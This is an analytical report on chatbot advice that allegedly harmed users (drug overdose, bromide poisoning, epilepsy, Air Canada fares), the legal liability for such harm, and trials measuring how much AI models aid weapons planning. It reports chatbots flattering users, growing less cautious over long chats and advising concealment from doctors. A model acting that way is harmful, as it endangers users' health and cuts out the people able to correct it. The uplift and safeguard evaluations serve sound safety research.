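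Nelson started using ChatGPT in 2023 for help with homework and computer problems. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that ChatGPT refused to answer when he began asking how to use drugs safely. Later it allegedly gave him advice, and praised him for "reducing risk" when he planned to take more of another drug. His parents allege that on the day he died, it suggested Xanax to relieve nausea caused by the kratom. The suit claims it did so without warning him of the risk, according to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*.

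His mother had once asked him whether the chatbot was always reliable. He answered that it could see everything on the internet and so "had to be right", according to the complaint as quoted in Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026).

Nelson was already experimenting with drugs, and combining Xanax with alcohol is dangerous even without kratom. How bad the advice was therefore depends largely on what he had told ChatGPT he was taking. Suggesting a sedative was a terrible mistake if he had mentioned alcohol, and a careful adviser would have asked if he hadn't. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the situation was heartbreaking and that OpenAI keeps working to make ChatGPT safer. His mother, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), said that the chatbot had ignored the growing danger and not actively encouraged him to get help.

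### A poisoning and a plane ticket

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Audrey Eichenberger, Stephen Thielke and Adam Van Buskirk, describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had been eating sodium bromide for three months.

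Blood tests showed bromide at more than 200 times the normal upper limit. The man developed paranoia and hallucinations, recovered with treatment, and left hospital after three weeks. Both his injury and its cause are well established.

What ChatGPT wrote is much less certain, because the doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked an older version of the chatbot what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The doctors suspected that the man had read about a substitution meant for another purpose, such as cleaning. If so, the answer could have been chemically correct and still have led to his poisoning, because the chatbot lacked information about why he was asking.

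The best-documented case is also the least serious. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that travellers could buy a ticket immediately and claim the discount afterwards. The airline's policy ruled out claims after the journey, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal looked at a screenshot of the chat, found that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot's answer, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may have been a much simpler program than ChatGPT.

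Other people allege much larger financial losses. In November 2025, Tech Justice Law Project and another law centre filed seven suits against OpenAI, some for families of people who died by suicide and others for survivors who say ChatGPT drew them into delusions. The survivors' alleged losses include debt and damaged professional reputations.

| Case | What the chatbot wrote | What the person did | What happened | That the advice made the difference |
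|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | Reported | Reported | Established | Alleged |
| Winters | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged |
| Nelson | Alleged | Alleged | Reported | Alleged |
| Bromide patient | Reported by the patient | Established | Established | Reported by the patient |
| Moffatt | Established | Established | Established | Established |

### Warnings that faded and relatives who objected

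The chatbots were cautious at first, advising Wan and Winters to see a doctor and refusing Nelson. They then became less cautious, over hours in one of Wan's conversations and over months for the other two. If this pattern is real, a safety test that asks a chatbot one question at a time will miss it. The evidence is good only for Wan, because the other two accounts come from complaints, and the people who wrote them had good reason to tell the story that way.

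In each of these cases, a relative also raised doubts. Wan's father begged her to listen to her doctors, Winters's family told him to seek care, and Nelson's mother asked whether the chatbot could be wrong. The users rejected these second opinions, which people often assume will catch a chatbot's mistakes. The chatbot was available all night, whereas a relative might have only one phone call a week to persuade the user.

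Wan and Winters already had reasons to distrust doctors. Wan's drugs had stopped working and then caused side effects that she thought her doctors didn't care about, and Winters had spent years without a diagnosis. The chatbot reinforced Wan's distrust by attributing doctors' recommendations to their wish to avoid risk. Winters alleges that he came to believe seeking medical attention could be lethal. Only Wan's case includes clear evidence of advice to hide something from a doctor, which is especially dangerous because it keeps the mistake from the person best placed to notice it.

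Wan was the most isolated. Winters had a wife and a daughter, and Nelson was a student who talked to his mother about what he was doing, so isolation doesn't seem necessary for this kind of harm. It also may not be typical of people who take personal questions to chatbots. In a British survey for the price-comparison service Uswitch, 21% of these people said they now confided more in friends and family, and 16% said they confided less.

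The bromide patient and Moffatt each acted on information that was wrong, or wrong for his purpose. The harm didn't depend on months of conversation or any attachment to a chatbot. Making chatbots less flattering might have helped Wan, but it would not have helped the other two.

Injuries from current models may not be publicly known yet. The three health lawsuits against OpenAI all concern GPT-4o, and the victims or their families filed them between eight and twelve months after the injury. If that delay is typical, most lawsuits over models released in the autumn of 2026 will not be filed until well into 2027. The lack of lawsuits over current models is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

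### From cases to rates

These cases are good evidence that chatbot advice can lead to serious harm. They can't show how often it does, because the public hears of a case only if somebody finds the conversation, connects it with what happened, and interests a lawyer, a reporter or a medical journal. Wan's parents found the chats on her phone while they were settling her affairs. If they hadn't been able to unlock it, her death would probably have been recorded as an ordinary result of epilepsy.

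It isn't publicly known what share of the serious injuries that follow chatbot advice comes to light. Suppose twenty are public. If one in ten comes to light, the true number is 200, and if one in a thousand does, it is 20,000. Nobody outside the AI companies has the records that would narrow this range. Even the companies, which have the conversations, usually can't see what users did afterwards. Hospitals see the injuries but rarely ask about chatbots.

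Other errors inflate the estimate. With so many users, a lot of people will happen to fall ill soon after a conversation. If one person in 2,000 has a pulmonary embolism in a year, about 55 of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions each day will have one within the next 24 hours, even if every answer is perfect. The real number is probably higher, because people who ask about their health are more likely to be ill. Winters's allegation rests on more than timing only because he says that the chatbot told him to keep still and that his doctors blamed keeping still.

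Even from a complete list of injuries, we couldn't tell whether chatbots make people less safe overall, because we would also need to know what the same people would have done without a chatbot. Some would have seen a doctor, some would have found worse advice on a forum, and some would have done nothing. A trial could compare similar people with and without a chatbot, but serious injuries are rare enough that it would have to be very large. Linking chat histories to medical records, with users' consent, looks more practical, though people who consent may differ from those who don't.

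### Surveys and incident databases

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking a sample of people directly. The July 2026 survey for Uswitch covered 2,000 UK adults. The pollster asked the 837 who had turned to AI for advice whether the advice had ever "turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem". Of these, 23% said yes, 64% said no and the rest weren't sure. From these results, Uswitch estimated that this had happened to about 5.4 million people across the country.

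The 23% amounts to roughly 190 people, and most of their problems were far less serious than those in the lawsuits. Embarrassment or upset was the most common, at 30%, followed by financial losses (25%), health scares (24%) and damaged relationships (21%). A health scare could mean a night in hospital or half an hour of worry before a pharmacist cleared things up. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as wrong advice and whether it had caused the problem, and nobody checked their conversations.

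The survey's estimate could be too low or too high. People who never found out that the advice was wrong would have answered no, and the survey couldn't include anyone who died after following it. Uswitch could also benefit from a high figure, because it sells a service that competes with asking a chatbot about household bills and "five million harmed" is likely to attract publicity. Its published questions don't ask about bad advice from people or websites, so we can't tell whether 23% is unusually high.

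Asking about more serious injuries would be of limited help, because even a few careless answers can outnumber the true reports of a rare event. Suppose that 1% of users have suffered a serious injury from acting on chatbot advice and all of them report it, while 3% of the others tick the wrong box or mistakenly blame the chatbot. About three quarters of the reports would then be false.

Incident databases are useful for finding cases and seeing what kinds of harm occur, but they reflect journalists' choices about what to cover. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, relies largely on news stories that people submit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that sorts news reports automatically. In both, an allegation can appear alongside an injury that doctors have confirmed. The number of entries could double in a year because there were twice as many injuries,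 twice as many users or just more reporters covering the subject.

### When the advice helped

The same kind of evidence shows chatbots helping people. In 2023 the American television programme *Today* reported on Alex, a boy who had seen 17 doctors over three years without learning what caused his pain. His mother typed the details of his scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds down the spinal cord and stretches it. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis and operated.

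Getting care quickly mattered more for Bethany Crystal. She wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT had urged her to go to an emergency department about red spots on her legs. Doctors there found immune thrombocytopenia, a severe shortage of the blood cells that stop bleeding. Without that advice, she might have gone the next day or waited until she bled.

These stories need the same scrutiny as the lawsuits. Doctors confirmed both diagnoses, but the accounts of what ChatGPT wrote come from the people who asked. Like the lawsuits, the stories are also a selected sample, because reporters rarely write about a chatbot that suggested a rare disease and was wrong. And we can't work out whether chatbots do more good than harm by comparing these stories with the lawsuits.

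The cases differ, though, in what people did after getting the answer. Alex's mother and Crystal took the suggestion to a doctor, who could examine the patient and reject it. If ChatGPT had been wrong, they would have lost some time and perhaps the cost of a visit. Wan didn't take her plan to anyone who could stop it, and Winters says that he stayed at home. When a chatbot wrongly tells someone to stay away from doctors, the mistake can go uncorrected until somebody calls an ambulance, whereas a doctor usually corrects a wrong suggestion to come in.

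That is a good reason for chatbots to lean towards sending people to a doctor, but false alarms also do harm. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, ChatGPT Health already rated about two thirds of the non-urgent cases as more urgent than they were. If millions of people followed advice like that, they would fill waiting rooms that others need, and some might learn to ignore correct warnings.

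## Legal responsibility when harm passes through the user's own decision

A company sued over a chatbot's answer can argue that the user caused the harm by choosing to act on it. Bowen Wan, for example, chose to take less of her medicine after reading a chatbot's answer, and Jake Moffatt chose to buy a plane ticket. One person's free choice often leaves others partly responsible, though, which weakens the argument. Companies usually have better defences, mainly that they had no legal duty to the reader or that the text is protected speech.

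### Duty, foreseeability and intervening acts

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against injuring someone. To win a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the defendant owed them this duty, failed to meet it and so caused the injury. The duty covers only foreseeable harm, meaning harm that a reasonable person would have expected.

An intervening act is something that happens between the defendant's carelessness and the injury. It typically ends the defendant's responsibility only when it was sufficiently unexpected or independent. A pharmacist who prints the wrong dose on a label is still liable even though the patient freely swallows the tablets, because people normally follow the label.

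What the person knew also matters. Someone who follows a wrong label on a medicine has chosen only to take the medicine, so they have a much stronger claim than someone who understood the danger and went ahead.

Courts can also divide the blame. Suppose a jury puts a user's losses at $1 million and finds the user 60% responsible. In California the user would still receive $400,000. In Florida the user would usually get nothing, because a 2023 law bars most negligence claims by people who are more than half to blame. Scott Winters lives in Florida and sued in California, but that doesn't guarantee that California's rule will apply.

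### A mushroom guide and a murder manual

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the book. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court applying California law, ruled for the publisher in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991).

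The readers had argued that the book was a defective product. Makers of defective products face strict liability, so they must pay for injuries even if they took every possible care. The judges held that this rule covers physical things such as tyres and insecticides, not the ideas in a book. They feared that applying it to ideas would deter people from sharing them. They also held that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts, or to warn readers that it hasn't checked them.

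The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). A hired killer had followed a manual for contract killers when he murdered a woman, her son and the son's nurse, and the victims' families sued the publisher. For the purposes of the ruling, the publisher agreed that it had intended to help criminals and had in fact helped this one, and argued only that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. The judges ruled that the amendment does not protect someone who deliberately helps others commit crimes, even when the help consists only of words.

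The case never reached a jury. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear the publisher's appeal. The publisher's insurer then decided not to risk a trial, according to IBPA, an association of book publishers.

The cases came out differently because of the publisher's intention. If readers' free choices had decided them, we might expect the opposite results, since murdering three people for money is a far more independent act than eating a mushroom that a guide seems to describe as safe. The Fourth Circuit added that free speech might still protect a publisher who merely knew, or could have foreseen, that someone might misuse its information.

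### Why chatbots are hard to compare with books

*Rice* offers little help to somebody injured by bad medical advice, because there's no sign that any AI company intends its users to hurt themselves. *Winter* looks more useful to the companies, but it depends on facts that don't hold for a chatbot. Putnam only sold what other people had written, whereas OpenAI's system writes each reply itself. Putnam also knew nothing about its readers, while ChatGPT had Wan's messages about her seizures, her drug and her plan to stop taking it, which made the danger much easier to foresee.

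The *Winter* judges allowed for exceptions. Earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the judges compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use to find their way. They suggested software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product. A schedule for reducing one patient's dose seems closer to a chart, while a chatbot's general explanation of how epilepsy drugs work seems closer to a book.

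A carmaker can be liable for defective brakes without knowing which driver's brakes will fail. OpenAI could likewise be liable even if, as is probably true, no employee read Wan's conversation and the company could not have foreseen this particular reply. It is harder to say whether the law should treat what a user types into a chatbot as something the company knows.

### Two early rulings on chatbots

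In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger brought a claim for negligent misrepresentation before the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Such a claim requires a careless false statement, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, so the decision to buy a ticket supported the claim by connecting the chatbot's mistake to the loss.

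Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. This was a small-claims decision about a company's description of its own prices, so it is weak authority for cases about medical advice.

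*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, involved a much more serious injury. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on the app Character.AI, died by suicide. The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, but she let most of the claims go ahead. Her ruling did not decide whether Garcia's allegations were true, because at that stage she had to assume they were.

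Florida law doesn't normally hold anyone liable for another person's suicide unless they had custody or control of that person, and nobody claimed that the companies had physical custody of the boy. Conway found that the companies still had a duty to take reasonable precautions, because by releasing the app they had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.

She also allowed the product claims, but only where they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, not the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction could be a problem for people injured by bad advice, because a wrong dose, for example, is part of the content rather than the design. Their lawyers may have to argue that the defect lies in how the company trained the system, for example to agree with users too readily.

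Free speech was the most disputed part of the ruling. According to AEI, a think tank, the defence argued that courts have consistently dismissed claims over harmful speech in the media, including speech that allegedly led to suicides. Conway accepted that the companies could defend their users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, a Georgia state court had suggested that such output could be speech.

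In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman argued that words strung together are obviously speech. He also called the line between an app's defects and its ideas "illusory", because design choices are themselves a form of expression. Goldman has the stronger argument on whether the output is speech, but that wouldn't decide the case, since *Rice* shows that people can sometimes sue over speech. He is also right that the line is blurred, because flattery is both a design choice and a matter of wording.

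His claim that courts can't treat a missing age check as a defect looks weaker now. He reasoned that the First Amendment forbids mandatory age checks online, but a month after the ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic sites.

No higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. ABC17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The ruling therefore shows that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but not that it would win at trial.

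### The suits against OpenAI

In November 2025, OpenAI responded to a suit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine by blaming his own conduct, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. This argument is strongest where a user worked hard to get around a safeguard. It is much weaker where the company knew that many people used its product in the same way, because it could have prepared for that misuse.

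At least three later suits allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. Winters made the claim in July 2026. Wan's parents made it in October over the schedule for reducing her drug dose, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The third, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), concerns advice on treating a man's mental health problems. The Winters and Wan suits are a few months old, so trials are probably a long way off.

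The claim is attractive partly because breaking a safety law can sometimes replace proof of carelessness, under a doctrine called negligence per se. Conway let Garcia use this doctrine with a different law. The injured person would still have to show that the breach caused the harm.

A licensing rule covers good advice as well as bad. If ChatGPT practised medicine when it planned Wan's doses, it arguably also did so when it suggested the correct diagnosis for Alex, the boy whose 17 doctors had missed it. Free speech protections may also limit licensing laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Texas could not punish a retired vet for emailing people advice about animals he hadn't examined.

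### New laws

The European Union's revised product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, so an injured person has to prove that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively hard to prove, a court can presume it when the evidence makes it likely. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm but not purely financial loss, so the directive would not have helped Moffatt.

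The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. Courts will therefore have to decide whether a harmful answer is a fault in the software or information, which is close to the problem Conway faced. A user's own carelessness can reduce or rule out compensation.

Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that the user was partly to blame.

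Other American laws restrict particular uses of chatbots:

| State | In effect since | Main rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not offer AI as a provider of mental health care | Fines of up to $15,000 |
| Illinois | August 2025 | AI may not provide therapy, though licensed therapists may use it for support tasks | Fines of up to $10,000 |
| New York | November 2025 | Companion chatbots must remind users that they are not human and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | State penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
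| California | January 2026 | AI may not imply that its health advice comes from a licensed professional | Professional licensing boards |
| California | January 2026 | Companion chatbots need a procedure for suicidal thoughts and extra protections for children | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

Most of these laws would do little for someone in Wan's position. She wanted help with an epilepsy drug, not therapy, and she knew that ChatGPT wasn't a doctor. The companion laws could apply to a general assistant that sustains a relationship with a user, but they focus on suicide and on users who mistake the chatbot for a person.

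### Incentives and their costs

The main argument for liability is that companies can prevent some injuries more cheaply than users can. After Conway's ruling, Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) said that the harm to young people was foreseeable and that the companies had a duty to prevent it. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and prevents five injuries that would cost their victims $4 million each. The safeguard is worth building because it prevents $20 million in losses, and a company that pays for every injury will build it. If only one victim in ten sues successfully, the company saves only $2 million in damages and has no financial reason to build it. Since many injuries probably never come to light, lawsuits may provide too little incentive even when the law favours the victims.

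But liability can make companies too cautious, because they pay for the harm their answers do without earning most of the benefit. Suppose a chatbot's answers about stopping medicines do users $5 million of good and $1 million of harm a year, and bring the company $200,000. If the company has to pay for all the harm, it will have the chatbot refuse to answer, and users will be $4 million worse off. People who can't easily see a doctor will lose the most.

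The free-speech group FIRE makes a broader version of this objection in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which describes AI as a pervasive tool for finding information and creating knowledge. Adults also have a right to make medical decisions that their doctors dislike. Someone determined to stop taking a drug is safer knowing that stopping suddenly is dangerous, but a company that fears being sued might tell them nothing.

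A negligence rule reduces this problem, because the company pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Courts would then have to decide what reasonable care means for a system that answers millions of health questions. If they judge the system as a whole, a company could defend itself by showing that the system makes fewer mistakes than doctors. If they judge each conversation separately, as they would with a doctor, that record won't excuse a reply that no competent doctor would have given. Judging each conversation seems fairer to the injured person, but it could penalise a company whose chatbot makes people safer on average.

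## How much AI answers help people who intend harm

Better advice from an AI system can help someone planning an attack or a fraud do more harm. To judge how much the system adds to that danger, researchers estimate its uplift, which is how much more someone can achieve with it than the same kind of person could with other resources.

### Two ways to express uplift

We can express uplift as the difference between a person's chance of success with the system and their chance without it, or as the ratio of the first to the second. If a system raises the chance from 1% to 3%, the difference is two percentage points and the ratio is 3. If it raises the chance from 40% to 42%, the difference is again two percentage points, but the ratio is only 1.05.

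The difference is more useful than the ratio for estimating harm. If 1,000 people try, either rise leads to about 20 more successes. A high ratio can still be a good early warning, because it shows that a barrier is weakening while successes are still rare.

Rare successes are very hard to study directly. A trial would need roughly 760 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 3%, and researchers could not let participants carry out an attack. They therefore mostly grade exam answers or written plans, which show how well people can prepare but not whether they would succeed.

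### The baseline

A chatbot's help has to be measured against what people could do with search engines and books, because much of the relevant science is already public. If 3 people in 100 succeed with a chatbot, and 2 of them would have succeeded with a library, the chatbot has added one success. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of definition, measuring what a model adds to public tools.

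Public tools keep changing, though, and many now contain AI. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic avoids this problem by comparing the model with the tools available in 2023. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead describes a small trial that compared novices who had the company's new model, Beam, with novices who had a rival model, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant.

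Reflection's baseline makes sense for deciding whether to release Beam, since a would-be attacker could use the rival model anyway. But if every developer reasons this way, the danger can grow a lot without any single release seeming to matter. Ten releases that each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% together multiply it by 2.6, and a small trial would probably fail to detect any of the individual increases.

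### Early trials and a hard exam

The first controlled trials found little evidence that language models help people plan attacks. The research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta and colleagues report that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (*p* = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time. But 15 teams were too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

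In January 2024, OpenAI published a larger trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

Models looked much more capable on the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which covers practical problems in virology. To get a question right, you have to pick every correct statement from a list and none of the wrong ones. A random guess succeeds once in 16 attempts when the list has four statements, and once in 1,024 when it has ten. Expert virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could search the internet, but averaged only about 22%. The best model at the time outperformed 94% of them, even in their own specialities, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight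 and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was scoring 58% by September 2026.

These scores are good evidence that models can answer questions that once required a specialist. But an exam supplies the right questions, which a novice may not know to ask. The models in the Oxford trial also did well on medical exams, but their scores barely predicted how well their users would do.

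### Planning trials

In 2025, Anthropic tested how much Claude helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten contractors who had up to two days to draft a plan. The control group used the internet, and the other group also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, according to Gupta and colleagues.

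If a perfect plan scores 100%, a ratio of 2.53 means the control group averaged less than 40%, which left plenty of room to improve. But in groups this small, one or two unusually good planners could have shifted the result a lot.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections than its earlier models had. Anthropic called this a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that the laboratories' tests were not strong evidence that amateurs could succeed, but that the precaution was largely justified anyway. That seems right to me only because the possible harm is so large; for a lesser danger, such thin evidence would

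 not justify much.

In a 2026 trial, biologists with doctorates but no experience of weapons had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for a difficult task that other scientists had already published. Graders checked the plans for 18 critical mistakes, any of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview system card reports an average of 4.3 such mistakes in plans written with that model and 6.6 in plans written with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview users did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete plan, and even the best contained two critical mistakes.

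A better average may therefore make little practical difference. If the 18 mistakes were equally likely and independent, the chance of avoiding them all would be about 0.03% with the older model and 0.7% with the newer one, a 27-fold increase but less than one percentage point. Real mistakes aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative. Someone with a perfect plan would still have to do all the laboratory work.

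### Novices at a computer

The best evidence on novices working at a computer comes from Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities. They gave 57 people eight sets of biology tasks, with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with language models and without them. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each did longer coding tasks either with the models or without them. People working without the models could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries.

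Models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of 12 percentage points, to about three and a half times what it was without them. Zhang and colleagues call this "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with models divided by the odds without them.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%. None of the experts could use a model, so these results don't show that a novice with AI performs as well as an expert with AI.

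In one long virology task, models didn't improve people's scores. People with them scored 53.4% and people without them 58.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. If so, models help novices partly by finding the right document, and help less when novices already have it. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests.

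The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a general test of laboratory biology, the best model scored 60.5% by itself, while novices with models scored 42.2%. The Oxford patients similarly failed to benefit from much of the information their models could provide. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so the scepticism that protects people from bad advice probably lowered these participants' scores.

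On one very hard exam, people using AI models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Some participants had found full questions from the exam online, which might explain part of their advantage.

Nearly 90% of the participants who had access to models gave no indication of difficulty with the safeguards. This is less alarming than it sounds, because AI annotators inferred the figure from what participants wrote, and many of the questions would have been ordinary for a biology student to ask.

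Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon at the time, measured separately how much a model helps people write a new plan and how much it helps them improve an existing one. They recruited people with a little relevant education and had them plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had a model from the start, a second had only a search engine, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

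The model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only for radiological attacks, so good instructions evidently don't always lead to good plans. The study also measures help with new plans better than help with revising them. Nobody spent a second day revising without the model, so any improvement on that day could have come partly from the extra time.

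All of these studies took place on paper or on a screen. Trials in which novices work in a real laboratory have found much less benefit.

### Novices, experts and groups

The same answer helps people by different amounts because they lack different things. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack practical skill. Organised groups can combine the information with their members' skills and equipment. Governments gain less relative to what they can already do, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they have specialists and advanced facilities to use it.

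Some biosecurity researchers think help to experts deserves more attention than help to novices. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they will probably benefit from a better model first. If companies wait for proof that novices can succeed, they may learn of the danger long after trained people have started misusing the models. Some past attackers were also trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and American investigators blamed the deadly anthrax letters of 2001 on a senior biodefence researcher, who died before any trial.

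If malice is equally common among novices and experts, a small gain for novices could outweigh a large one for experts, because there are far more novices. The United States has over 300 million people, of whom perhaps 200,000 have doctorates in biology, or about one in 1,500.

How much AI answers help people who intend harm depends on how likely novices were to succeed without them. Suppose there are 1,500 malicious novices for every malicious expert, and a model raises the expert's chance of success from 1% to 1.5%. That adds 0.005 expected successes. If the model also triples each novice's chance from one in a million to three in a million, the novices together add 0.003, less than the expert does. If it triples their chance from one in 100,000 instead, they add 0.03, six times as much as the expert. Nobody knows the real figures well enough to choose between these cases.

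Some evidence suggests that expertise makes a model more useful. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while other users carried the errors forward. Several evaluators of Mythos Preview, however, thought the model helped users most in the areas they knew least about. One of them cautioned that this impression may be unreliable, because people are worse at spotting mistakes outside their own field.

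Specialist training can matter less when the team includes someone who is good at using AI. In a defensive exercise with Mythos 5.1, five biologists, some of them plant specialists and the others general microbiologists, were each paired with an AI expert to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. The plant specialists scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Five teams are too few to show how much specialist knowledge usually adds.

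Reports of attempted misuse suggest that experts seek help as well as novices. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes users who included scientists and state-backed research groups. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked one request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more dangerous. A scientist might propose such work without wanting to hurt anyone. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show who asks most often.

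### When companies tighten their safeguards

AI companies use these tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats (Fortune, 2025). In July 2025, ChatGPT Agent became the first product to receive that rating, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the product could provide such help.

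A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the CB-2 threshold if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones.

Anthropic treats its most capable recent models as having reached CB-1, though it isn't certain they have, and has judged that none has reached CB-2. In June 2026 it said the CB-2 judgment was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5, a less capable model released that month, gave limited help to people who lacked the ability to develop such weapons, but it was unsure how much the model might speed up people with expertise.

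The latest results, for Mythos 5.2 in November, are similar. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a system card reporting that 13 of 16 participants in a biology exercise thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days. But no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

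Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but wants Anthropic to explain what score would have put it above that threshold. The complaint is fair because the decision relies heavily on the opinions of small panels. Of the three chemists who assessed Mythos 5.1, two rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a zero.

These results also don't measure the effect of answers alone. Anthropic gave its models search and research tools for many of the tests, and ChatGPT Agent can act on a user's behalf. The same model might help less if it could only give answers.

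### Propaganda

People can use AI-written text directly as propaganda, without a laboratory. Ortutay reports that Anthropic found state-sponsored groups, including some that spread propaganda, among those misusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026.

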